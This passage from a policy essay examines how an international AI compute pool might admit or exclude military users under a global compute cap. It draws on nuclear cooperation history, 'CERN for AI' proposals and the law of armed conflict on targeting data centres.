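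The countermeasure also misses growth in civilian work that the pool absorbs. Suppose the state's scientists needed 90 units by the following year, and a cap kept the home total at 100. Without the pool, the government would have to cut the army to 10 units or give the scientists less than they needed. With the pool, the scientists get 30 of their 90 units from it, and the army keeps 40 at home. The members see no switch, because nobody has moved any work out of a home computing centre. But if the government would have put the scientists first, the army has 30 more units than it would have had without the pool.

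Critics made the same argument about uranium when President Bush announced in 2005 that he would seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India. They said that if India could import fuel for its power stations, it could save its own limited uranium for bombs. Inspectors could not prevent this by tracking the imported fuel, even if they accounted for every rod.

### A reactor given for peaceful purposes

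In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes. In 1974 India set off a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from the reactor and said the explosion was peaceful. The United States responded by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules, and stopped nuclear exports to India a few years later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*.

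The reactor had done civilian research for years, so the suppliers might not have learned much by asking in 1960 what it was for. The same could happen with a trained model. A university might build a vehicle finder in good faith for traffic planners, and a later government might order the university to hand it over.

One case can't establish how often civilian help leads to a weapon, and political scientists who have compared many countries disagree. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries that received help under civilian nuclear cooperation agreements in the second half of the twentieth century were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found a similar link for the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical aid related to making and processing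 nuclear fuel. But Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers counted different things. Help with fuel processing is much closer to help with making a bomb than a power station is. Miller's explanation also allows that a civilian programme may tempt a government to seek a bomb. The programme makes the country more capable, but foreign intelligence services then watch it more closely, and it has more to lose from sanctions because it depends on foreign suppliers. The other two studies don't prove that aid causes weapons programmes, because a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for civilian help, and statistical controls can't fully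 correct for that.

A large advantage of a compute pool over a reactor sale is that the hardware stays with the operator. Canada could not shut down the CIRUS reactor from Ottawa, but a pool's operator can lock out a member in minutes. The only things that leave the pool are trained models, people who have learned how to train them and, eventually, old chips.

The Intourist task force worried about the last of these. IBM planned to replace one of the two computers later, and the task force wanted to be sure the old one didn't go to an unknown user. A pool may replace hundreds of thousands of chips every few years. If the members sold them to the highest bidder or divided them among themselves, many could end up in military computing centres with no restrictions on their use. The members could destroy the chips, which would waste money, or sell them only under a contract that allowed inspection,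 which would require inspectors at every buyer's site.

Models and people are harder to keep from armies. The operator could keep the most capable models on its own machines, but an engineer who later joined a missile laboratory would still know which methods had failed, and that knowledge might save the laboratory more time than any file.

### What an army still loses

Even with all these routes open, a civilian-only rule denies an army more than an account, mainly because none of the routes lets it use the whole pool at once.

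Moving civilian work off a state's own machines frees only those machines for the army. In the example above, the army could have at most 100 units at one time, even if every civilian job in the country moved out. But a state that used its yearly share of the pool in three months would have 120 units there at once. An army allowed into the pool could use them to train a model too big for any computer at home. A civilian-only rule denies it these largest jobs, unless it can disguise one. Large jobs are also harder to disguise, because a job that fills much of the pool would get the most attention from the staff and from every member waiting in the queue.

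Work on secret data would also have to stay at home, in whatever extra capacity the state could free there.

**Delay** is the effect with the best historical support. India waited more than a year for a weaker weather computer than it wanted, and never got a second one despite two more years of argument. Its scientists took about three years to build a replacement. The Soviet bloc could legally read IBM's manuals but still took years to produce computers that would run IBM's software. Three years is a long time in AI, where a model can be badly out of date after one year. But delay matters much less if a state was going to build its own machine anyway, and a refusal may make it more determined to do so.

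An army that trains a vehicle-detection model under a traffic planner's name also has to pay for a convincing civilian project, keep its tank photographs on another network and do the last stage of training outside the pool. Its engineers can't ask the pool's staff for help with their real problem. The army has to trust everyone who knows the truth to keep quiet, perhaps for years, even if they quarrel with their manager or move abroad. Exposure is a real risk, because most of the Commerce Department's cases started with tips from people in the industry.

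The rule gives the other members grounds for expulsion if the secret comes out, so they can act without first arguing about whether military work is wrong. Expulsion would also undo some of the gain from fungibility. The state with 30 units at the pool would have to bring its cancer research home and take machines back from the army, or tell its scientists to stop. The more civilian work it had moved, the worse this would be. The pool has more leverage than IBM had over Intourist, because Intourist's computer could keep running for a while without IBM's spare parts.

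A civilian-only rule can reassure members even if it has gaps, provided they know what the gaps are. A government that joins the pool can tell its parliament that no other member's army will openly train targeting models on machines it helped to buy, but it can't honestly promise that no army will benefit. National Academies' *High-Performance Computing* made a related suggestion about Russia in the 1990s, that Western controls could be relaxed if Russia showed it could keep advanced technology from military users, and that trust would have to grow through small steps. For a compute pool, a few years of uneventful inspection reports would help build that trust.

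Exceptions to a civilian-only rule would quickly destroy the reassurance it gives. In October 1976 the White House approved the sale of a Control Data computer to China, knowing that the terms fell short of its own safeguard rules. The secretary of state had decided that the sale was good for American foreign policy. The White House attached other conditions and said the exception set no precedent, but the Soviet Union would have had a fair complaint if it had read the memo. In a compute pool, the other members would read such a memo and could make the same complaint.

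## What would each admission rule do to a global compute cap?

If a pool turns an army away, the army will run its work on other computers. Under a global compute cap, the members must then decide whether those computers count towards the limit.

Suppose ten states sign a treaty that lets each of them own 60 units of compute, and together they build a pool of 400, making the global cap 1,000 units. An even split of the pool gives each state another 40, so it can use 100 in all. Each state's army wants 20. These figures are invented, and real states would not be so equal, but they show what changes when the army's computers are counted in a different part of the accounts.

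### Three places to put an army's computers

The army's 20 units could come out of the national quota of 60, leaving civilians with 40 units at home and 40 in the pool. The global total would stay at 1,000, but civilians would get half of their compute from the pool, compared with 40% if there were no army. If a dispute over fees shut the pool, civilians would lose half their compute and the army would lose none. A government that cared mainly about its army might therefore have little reason to settle the dispute quickly.

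Members could instead exempt armies from the cap. Each state keeps 60 civilian units and adds 20 military ones, so the true total is 1,200. It would probably keep growing, because governments could make room for more units by relabelling civilian ones as military. For example, a government could transfer a 10-unit data centre from its science ministry to its defence ministry, where the same staff would run much the same models. Those 10 units would no longer count towards the cap, so the government could buy 10 more for civilians and own 90 units instead of 80. If all ten governments did this, the total would reach 1,300, and they could do it again the following year.

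Other members would notice this, because only a few companies make the chips and members could add up their sales to see that far more than 1,000 units existed. But they could not show that any one state had broken the treaty, because each could say its army needed the extra. A ceiling of 20 exempt units per state would stop the growth, but the cap would then be 1,200 units, with 200 of them closed to inspectors. Negotiators could reach the same total by raising each quota to 80 and inspecting everything.

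An exemption would also favour whoever is already ahead. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. If negotiators divided the 600 national units in those proportions, the United States would get 450 and China 90. An exemption worth a third of each quota would add 150 American units and only 30 Chinese ones, widening the gap from 360 units to 480. China might refuse to sign, or it might sign and start relabelling.

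The third possibility is to reserve national quotas for civilians and make armies use the pool. Ten armies would take 200 of its 400 units. The totals would be the same as when armies use the national quotas, but the pool's staff, who come from ten countries, could see when each army's jobs start and how big they are. Even if the staff didn't know what a job was for, an army's neighbours would know from a sudden jump in its use that something was happening. The army would object because its neighbours would welcome that information.

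Armies would also compete for compute time when they needed it most. In a crisis, ten armies might each want 60 units at once, a total of 600 from a pool of 400. A defence ministry could hardly plan on getting compute when its enemy was competing for the same pool.

| Where armies compute | Civilian units | Military units | Total | Civilian compute that comes from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
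| Inside national quotas | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Exempt from the cap | 1,000 | 200, and likely to grow | 1,200 or more | 40% |
| Only in the pool | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 25% |

### Agreements that leave armies out

AI agreements so far have mostly taken the second route. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence and does not oblige its parties to apply it to national security work. The UN General Assembly limited the scientific panel on AI it set up in 2025 to non-military matters. Finabel (2026), which promotes cooperation between European armies, found no binding EU or international legislation on the use of AI in conflict. The general law of war still applies, and Finabel wants the EU to regulate military AI in line with it.

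Exempting armies would damage a compute cap more than a safety law. A law that requires testing for a hospital's diagnostic model still benefits patients even if an army's translation model is exempt. But a cap limits total compute, so if military compute is left out, the count will be too low. The exemption also affects states that never use it, because they have to worry about how much compute their neighbours are using it to hide.

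The word "exclusively" in the AI Act might be worth borrowing. A treaty could exempt only data centres with no civilian users. The government in the example could still transfer its science ministry's data centre to the army, but the universities would then have to leave. The government would lose little by relabelling if the data centre had few outside users to begin with, or if the army hired the scientists.

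A military exemption would do even more damage to a treaty that banned training the most capable models than to a compute cap. A cap of 1,000 units can still work if total use is off by 50, but a single exempt military laboratory could train a forbidden model and defeat the whole ban. The treaty would have to hold armed forces to the same limits as everyone else and include a way to inspect them. That is much more intrusive than anything in the AI Act or the Council of Europe's convention.

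### What the "CERN for AI" plans want from defence

Several groups have proposed a pooled AI project named after or inspired by CERN. They disagree about defence, and some are unsure.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, defines his plan as "for civilian rather than military purposes". The United States would lead it, and he hopes every country, including China, would eventually take part. But he calls military use one of the hardest parts of the plan and offers two quite different answers.

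Brundage discusses two options. The first is to keep militaries out of the project and negotiate separate arms-control agreements on less advanced AI, such as lethal autonomous weapons. The project's technology might then help detect violations, including secret chip production. The second is to admit militaries for defensive work and distribute the results worldwide, so that no one gains an offensive advantage in any region. Brundage does not claim to know whether the second option would make sense or be feasible.

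He also gives states a military reason to join a civilian project. As the project grows, their adversaries' military AI would shrink as a fraction of the world's AI capacity, so member states could spend less on their own military AI. In the ten-state example, armies inside the national quotas hold 200 of 1,000 units, or 20%. If members agreed to raise the cap and enlarge the pool from 400 units to 900, the armies' share would fall to about 13%. This works only if military compute counts towards a quota, because exempt armies could expand their compute as fast as the pool grew.

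The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has a more European plan that includes defence. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, asks for €30 billion to €35 billion over three years and divides the work into two security tiers. Most research would be in an open lower tier. The upper tier would hold dangerous models, a unit that assesses AI risks, and "certain defensive technology programs". The paper's examples of these programs are automated cybersecurity, flagging disinformation and gathering intelligence.

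A few months later the think tank published an institutional design, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). The institution's founding members would be EU and other European Economic Area states, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Research with dual-use potential would almost always stay with in-house teams. *Building CERN for AI* compares the arrangement to a building where some partners see the lobby and only the most trusted get keys to the vault.

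Trust matters more in this design than whether a user is civilian. For instance, the institution could refuse a company from a full member state if the company had ties to an untrusted government. Nor is the design based on an objection to military institutions, since it borrows much of its research structure from the Pentagon's DARPA, mainly because of the freedom DARPA gives the people who run its programmes.

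Abecassis and colleagues are the most open about military benefits. Their memo, published by the Paris Peace Forum, calls for a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with strong AI research that are too small to keep up with the United States and China alone. They expect the partnership to help its members "strengthen their military capabilities", even if it never fully catches up. They also warn that defence planners should not rely on AI systems if someone else can revoke their legal right to use them. A civilian-only rule would fit badly with this plan because it would deny members' armies that right from the start.

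Of the three plans, those that include fewer rivals leave more room for defence. Brundage wants to include China and starts from a civilian project. The European design limits full membership to close partners and allows some defensive work. The bridge-power plan excludes both leading AI powers and counts military strength as a benefit. Three is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because members mind military work less when they don't expect to be its target.

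Chatham House describes another version, whose supporters want the institution to do safety research and leave building AI systems to others. Armies would have less use for such an institution, much as they had little use for a particle physics laboratory. It would also be a poor substitute for pooled compute under a global cap, because states would still need somewhere to run their largest computing jobs.

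### Five rules for the pool

The comparison below assumes that armies' compute counts towards national quotas, so the cap is 1,000 units whichever rule the pool adopts. The rules differ in how much of that total can go to military work and in what they tempt members to do.

| Rule | Most that one state could lawfully give to military work | Most likely to refuse | Easiest abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
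| User-based bar | 60 units | States whose universities do a lot of military research | Accusing a rival's laboratories of military ties |
| Purpose-based bar | 60 units, while the army's peaceful work moves to the pool | States that won't show their projects to foreign reviewers | Disguising military projects |
| Separated partition of 100 units | 70 units | Neutral states | Enlarging the partition |
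| National share, used freely | 100 units | Neutral states and nervous neighbours | Buying other members' shares |
| Permitted security tasks, up to 20 units | 62 units | States that expect to be spied on | Calling offensive work defensive |

CERN comes close to a user-based bar in practice, since it has turned institutes away because of their military research. In the example, such a rule would leave armies with only their national quotas. It would also hurt some states more than others. If half of a country's eligible research teams work in institutes with military ties, the country may be able to use only 20 of the 40 units it pays for in the pool. China would be likely to refuse such terms, and so would any country whose best AI developers had defence contracts.

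The cap makes a user-based bar more tempting to abuse. If an accusation against a rival's main universities were upheld, the rival could lose its whole share of the pool, or 40 of its 100 units. Because the cap would prevent it from buying replacements, a few well-chosen allegations might do more damage than an export ban. Each member would therefore have a strong interest in who sat on the panel that heard such cases.

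Brundage's definition suggests a purpose-based bar, and Discoverer in Bulgaria already has one. It lets an army bring its peaceful work to the pool. Suppose 5 of each army's 20 units go to weather forecasting and medical research. Those jobs move to the pool, and the army uses the freed machines for weapons work, which grows by a third, from 15 units to 20, while the total stays under the cap. This is fungibility again, except that the army moves its own work.

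States that do not want foreign reviewers reading their scientists' plans would be the most likely to refuse. Besides the familiar problem of applicants disguising military projects, reviewers can abuse the process. A reviewer from a rival country could find a military purpose in almost any good proposal on robotics, satellite images or new materials, and delay it for a year by asking for more details. The members could set reviewers a deadline and require them to give reasons, but a clever reviewer would usually be able to justify an unfair objection.

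### How separate is a separated partition?

Juijn and colleagues' upper tier is the closest these proposals come to a *separated partition*, a closed part of the facility with its own users and rules. CERN's fence between civilian and military research groups is a simple physical version. A pool could reserve 100 of its 400 units for defence work, or 10 for each member.

A locked room would make the cap easier to enforce, because inspectors could confirm that it held only 100 chips without knowing what the chips were doing. The operator could also read the electricity meter and cut the power if a member broke the treaty. Inspectors and the operator would not have this access to an army's own data centre at home.

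Members could make the partition neutral between civilian and military work by counting its use against the user's national quota. A state that took 10 units for its army in the partition would have to give up 10 at home. It could then give at most 60 units to military work, as under a user-based bar, but the other members could see where some of those units were. It's hard to see why an army would volunteer for this unless the pool's machines were much better than its own.

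Sharing the partition would be difficult. If ten armies use the same 100 units, each has to trust that the others can't read its files. Giving each army its own isolated 10 units would keep its secrets safer, but no army could then run a job larger than 10 units, and each has 60 at home. The armies would lose the short bursts on a very large machine that make a pool attractive. Allies could share units more easily, so the pool might end up with one partition for each alliance.

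Security would also have to be very strong. Juijn and colleagues measure it on the RAND Corporation's five-level scale. A system at level three can probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest insiders, and one at level four can probably stop most routine operations by the world's leading hacking agencies. Only a level-five system might stop those agencies when they make a target a top priority, and RAND roughly estimates that they might then spend $1 billion.

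The upper tier in the European plan starts at security levels three and four. That might be enough for a club of allies, at least for less sensitive work. In a pool that included both the United States and China, the most capable attackers would be members, with engineers on the staff and a seat on the board. Petropoulos and colleagues expect that security may eventually need a complete overhaul, with wider use of clearances and more vetting. Brundage wants the project to work towards level five before it tries to build more capable AI, and he warns that today's AI data centres are either large and insecure or small and secure.

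Brundage also describes a more modest kind of sharing, in which several companies use the same power supply and guards but keep separate chips. Armies could do this too. They would save money on fences, substations and cooling plant, but not on the chips, which are the expensive part. Whoever controls the building would still control the power, and Abecassis and colleagues warn that a data centre's operator may be able to exploit its physical access to the machines.

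Secrecy inside the partition could also make other members suspicious of the whole project. Brundage raises a similar problem with dividing up a project's technical secrets, which limits what one leaker can give away but, if taken too far, could make it impossible to earn outsiders' trust. A pool with a sealed military partition would face that difficulty whenever it sought funding.

Neutral states would be the most likely to refuse a military partition, because they would be helping to pay for a facility that armed forces use, even if their own scientists never used that part. Members could charge the military users for the partition, much as the European Space Agency lets states choose whether to pay for its security programme. But the easiest abuse is to expand the partition gradually and legally. A partition of 100 units could grow to 120 when the chips are replaced, then to 150 after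 a crisis, with members who object told each time that the machines are already installed.

### Shares and lists

On the Space Station, each partner decides whether a use of its own part is peaceful. The equivalent for compute is a national share of 40 units that each state may use as it likes. In a related proposal, Abecassis and colleagues suggest that licensing rights and access could depend on what a member contributes. They also cite a French-British project in which computing centres train a model together while each keeps its own data.

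Of the five rules, this one makes compute under the cap easiest to count. A state with 100 units gains nothing by calling them civilian or military, so it has no reason to relabel them, and inspectors only have to count them. But because the rule treats civilian and military use alike, it also offers the least reassurance. In principle, every state could give all of its units to its army, which would turn the pool into a shared arsenal.

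Great powers would probably find a national share the easiest rule to accept, because they would not have to explain how they used it. Small neutral states, and any country that borders a member it fears, would find it the hardest. A government could tell its parliament that it had paid only for its own 40 units, but the shared buildings, power supply and bulk discount on chips would also have made its neighbour's 40 units cheaper.

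Trading shares is the easiest way to abuse the system. If three poor members each sell their 40 units to a rich one, the rich one has 220 units while most of the others have 100, and the shares still add up to 1,000. The sellers may be happy with the money. Members who wanted to prevent this could forbid sales or limit them to, say, 10 units a year. They would then need to watch for a state that kept its share on paper but used it to run another state's jobs as a favour.

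A list of permitted security tasks starts from a civilian-only rule and adds exceptions. The EU's 2021 rules for EuroHPC were a loose version, giving the EU supercomputer time for essential security and defence work. Juijn and colleagues name their three defensive programmes. Brundage would consider defensive military work and let the project give some technology to intelligence services if that did not make the project seem less neutral to its members. He also imagines the US National Security Agency regularly trying to break into the project to test its defences.

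That last example shows how a list can help, because the agency would be doing security work that mainly benefits civilian scientists. But the agency would also learn exactly how to break in. Brundage concedes that government help with security can be hard to distinguish from a project that the security agencies have captured, or appear to have captured. In a pool that includes rivals, members might insist that a team from several countries do the testing and report every weakness to all members.

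The effect on the cap is small if the members limit the compute reserved for listed tasks. If they reserve 20 units, an even split gives each state only 2 more than the 60 it could already give to its army. The members could also require users to share their results, so that a model for spotting hackers would protect everyone and give no army an advantage over the others.

The first problem is the wording of the list. EU members may accept "gathering intelligence", though some have been caught spying on each other, but rivals would be unlikely to agree to it. Even "cybersecurity" is loose enough that a state could describe a year of offensive work as "defensive testing", and the description would be partly true.

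The members could reduce this risk by listing outputs, such as reported flaws, instead of whole fields. They could also require every member's consent to add a task, but any member could then block a task that might be urgent, such as testing a dangerous new model.

All five rules depend on whether the two largest AI powers, the United States and China, would sign. Chatham House notes that most leading AI laboratories are in these two countries, and that it is arguably harder to found an international body now than just after the Second World War. The national share rule requires the least of the two powers. But it is also the rule that would bring their armies into the pool, and many smaller states would join partly to get away from those armies.

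### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

An admission rule may also affect whether an enemy can lawfully bomb the pool. Opponents of military work at DESY in Hamburg raised the fear that such work could make their own site a lawful target.

Under the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, an object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a similar definition, which it reads more widely to include objects that help an enemy sustain its war effort. The International Committee of the Red Cross rejects that wider reading.

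A data centre is normally a civilian object. It could become a lawful target if an army at war used it every night to pick targets from drone footage, because it would be part of the fighting and the army would fight worse without it. A centre used to forecast storms for farmers would remain civilian, even if some of the farmers had sons in the army.

Training is harder to classify than running a model. Suppose the pool trains a drone-vision model in March and the army copies it to its own computers in April. Bombing the pool in May would not remove the model from the drones. An attacker would have to argue that the army was about to train a better model there, and "purpose" covers intended future use. The pool's members might therefore lower the risk by letting armies train models there but never run them for operations. This would not help much if an army retrained its model every week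 as the enemy changed its camouflage.

Even when the two conditions are met, the attacker must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. At a shared data centre, that harm includes the deaths of staff and damage to civilian machines. Lawyers disagree about how far to count knock-on effects, such as a hospital losing its records, and about whether data are an "object" that the law protects.

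NATO's attack on Serbian state television in April 1999 shows how hard these judgements are. The bombing killed sixteen people, and the station was broadcasting again within hours. NATO said the building was also part of the army's communications network. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal thought the attack was legally acceptable if it was meant to disrupt that network, and recommended no investigation. Human rights groups disagreed. The owners of a shared building can therefore expect a legal dispute after an attack, but that would not protect the building.

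Early in its 2022 invasion, Russia hit a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile, according to Microsoft, which was helping Ukraine move its data to computers in other countries. Moving the data abroad protected it partly because Russia would have had to attack a NATO member to destroy it. A pool in a neutral or well-defended country would have some of the same protection, but less if the host was one of the countries at war.

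### Would a partition protect the civilian side?

A software-only partition would not protect civilian users from a bomb. If the army's jobs run on the same racks as a university's, a missile cannot hit one without hitting the other. The university's losses would still count as civilian harm, but the attacker might decide that the military advantage outweighed them. A cyberattack could be more selective, though it might also spread.

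Separate rooms are not much better, because they share a roof, a power supply and usually a cooling plant. An enemy that wants to stop the army's computers may find it easier to destroy the substation, which arguably contributes to military action by powering them. All 400 units would lose power, including the 300 that never did any military work.

If military computing has a separate building with its own power and cooling, the civilian side has a real argument that its building remains a civilian object and that an attacker with accurate enough weapons must aim only at the military one. This protects the civilian building only if the enemy knows which building is which and believes it. If the operator runs military jobs in the civilian building whenever the other is full, the enemy will eventually find out, and each job will weaken the civilian building's claim to protection. An army would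 press hardest for this overflow in emergencies, so the operator would need a rule that forbids it even then.

Separate sites would be safer still. Under the protocol, states should also, as far as feasible, keep military targets away from cities and move civilians away from those targets. Juijn and colleagues suggest one to five compute hubs for their project, away from the main research centre, and Abecassis and colleagues want a few core facilities rather than one. A pool built this way could put all its defence work at one remote hub, but the military and civilian hubs could then no longer easily combine their chips for one very large job.

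In a pool shared by rivals, an attacker may also own part of the facility it attacks. In the ten-state example, a member that bombed the pool would destroy 40 units of its own compute, two-fifths of what it could lawfully use, which might make it hesitate. But if the other members had locked it out when the war began, it would have no usable compute there left to lose.
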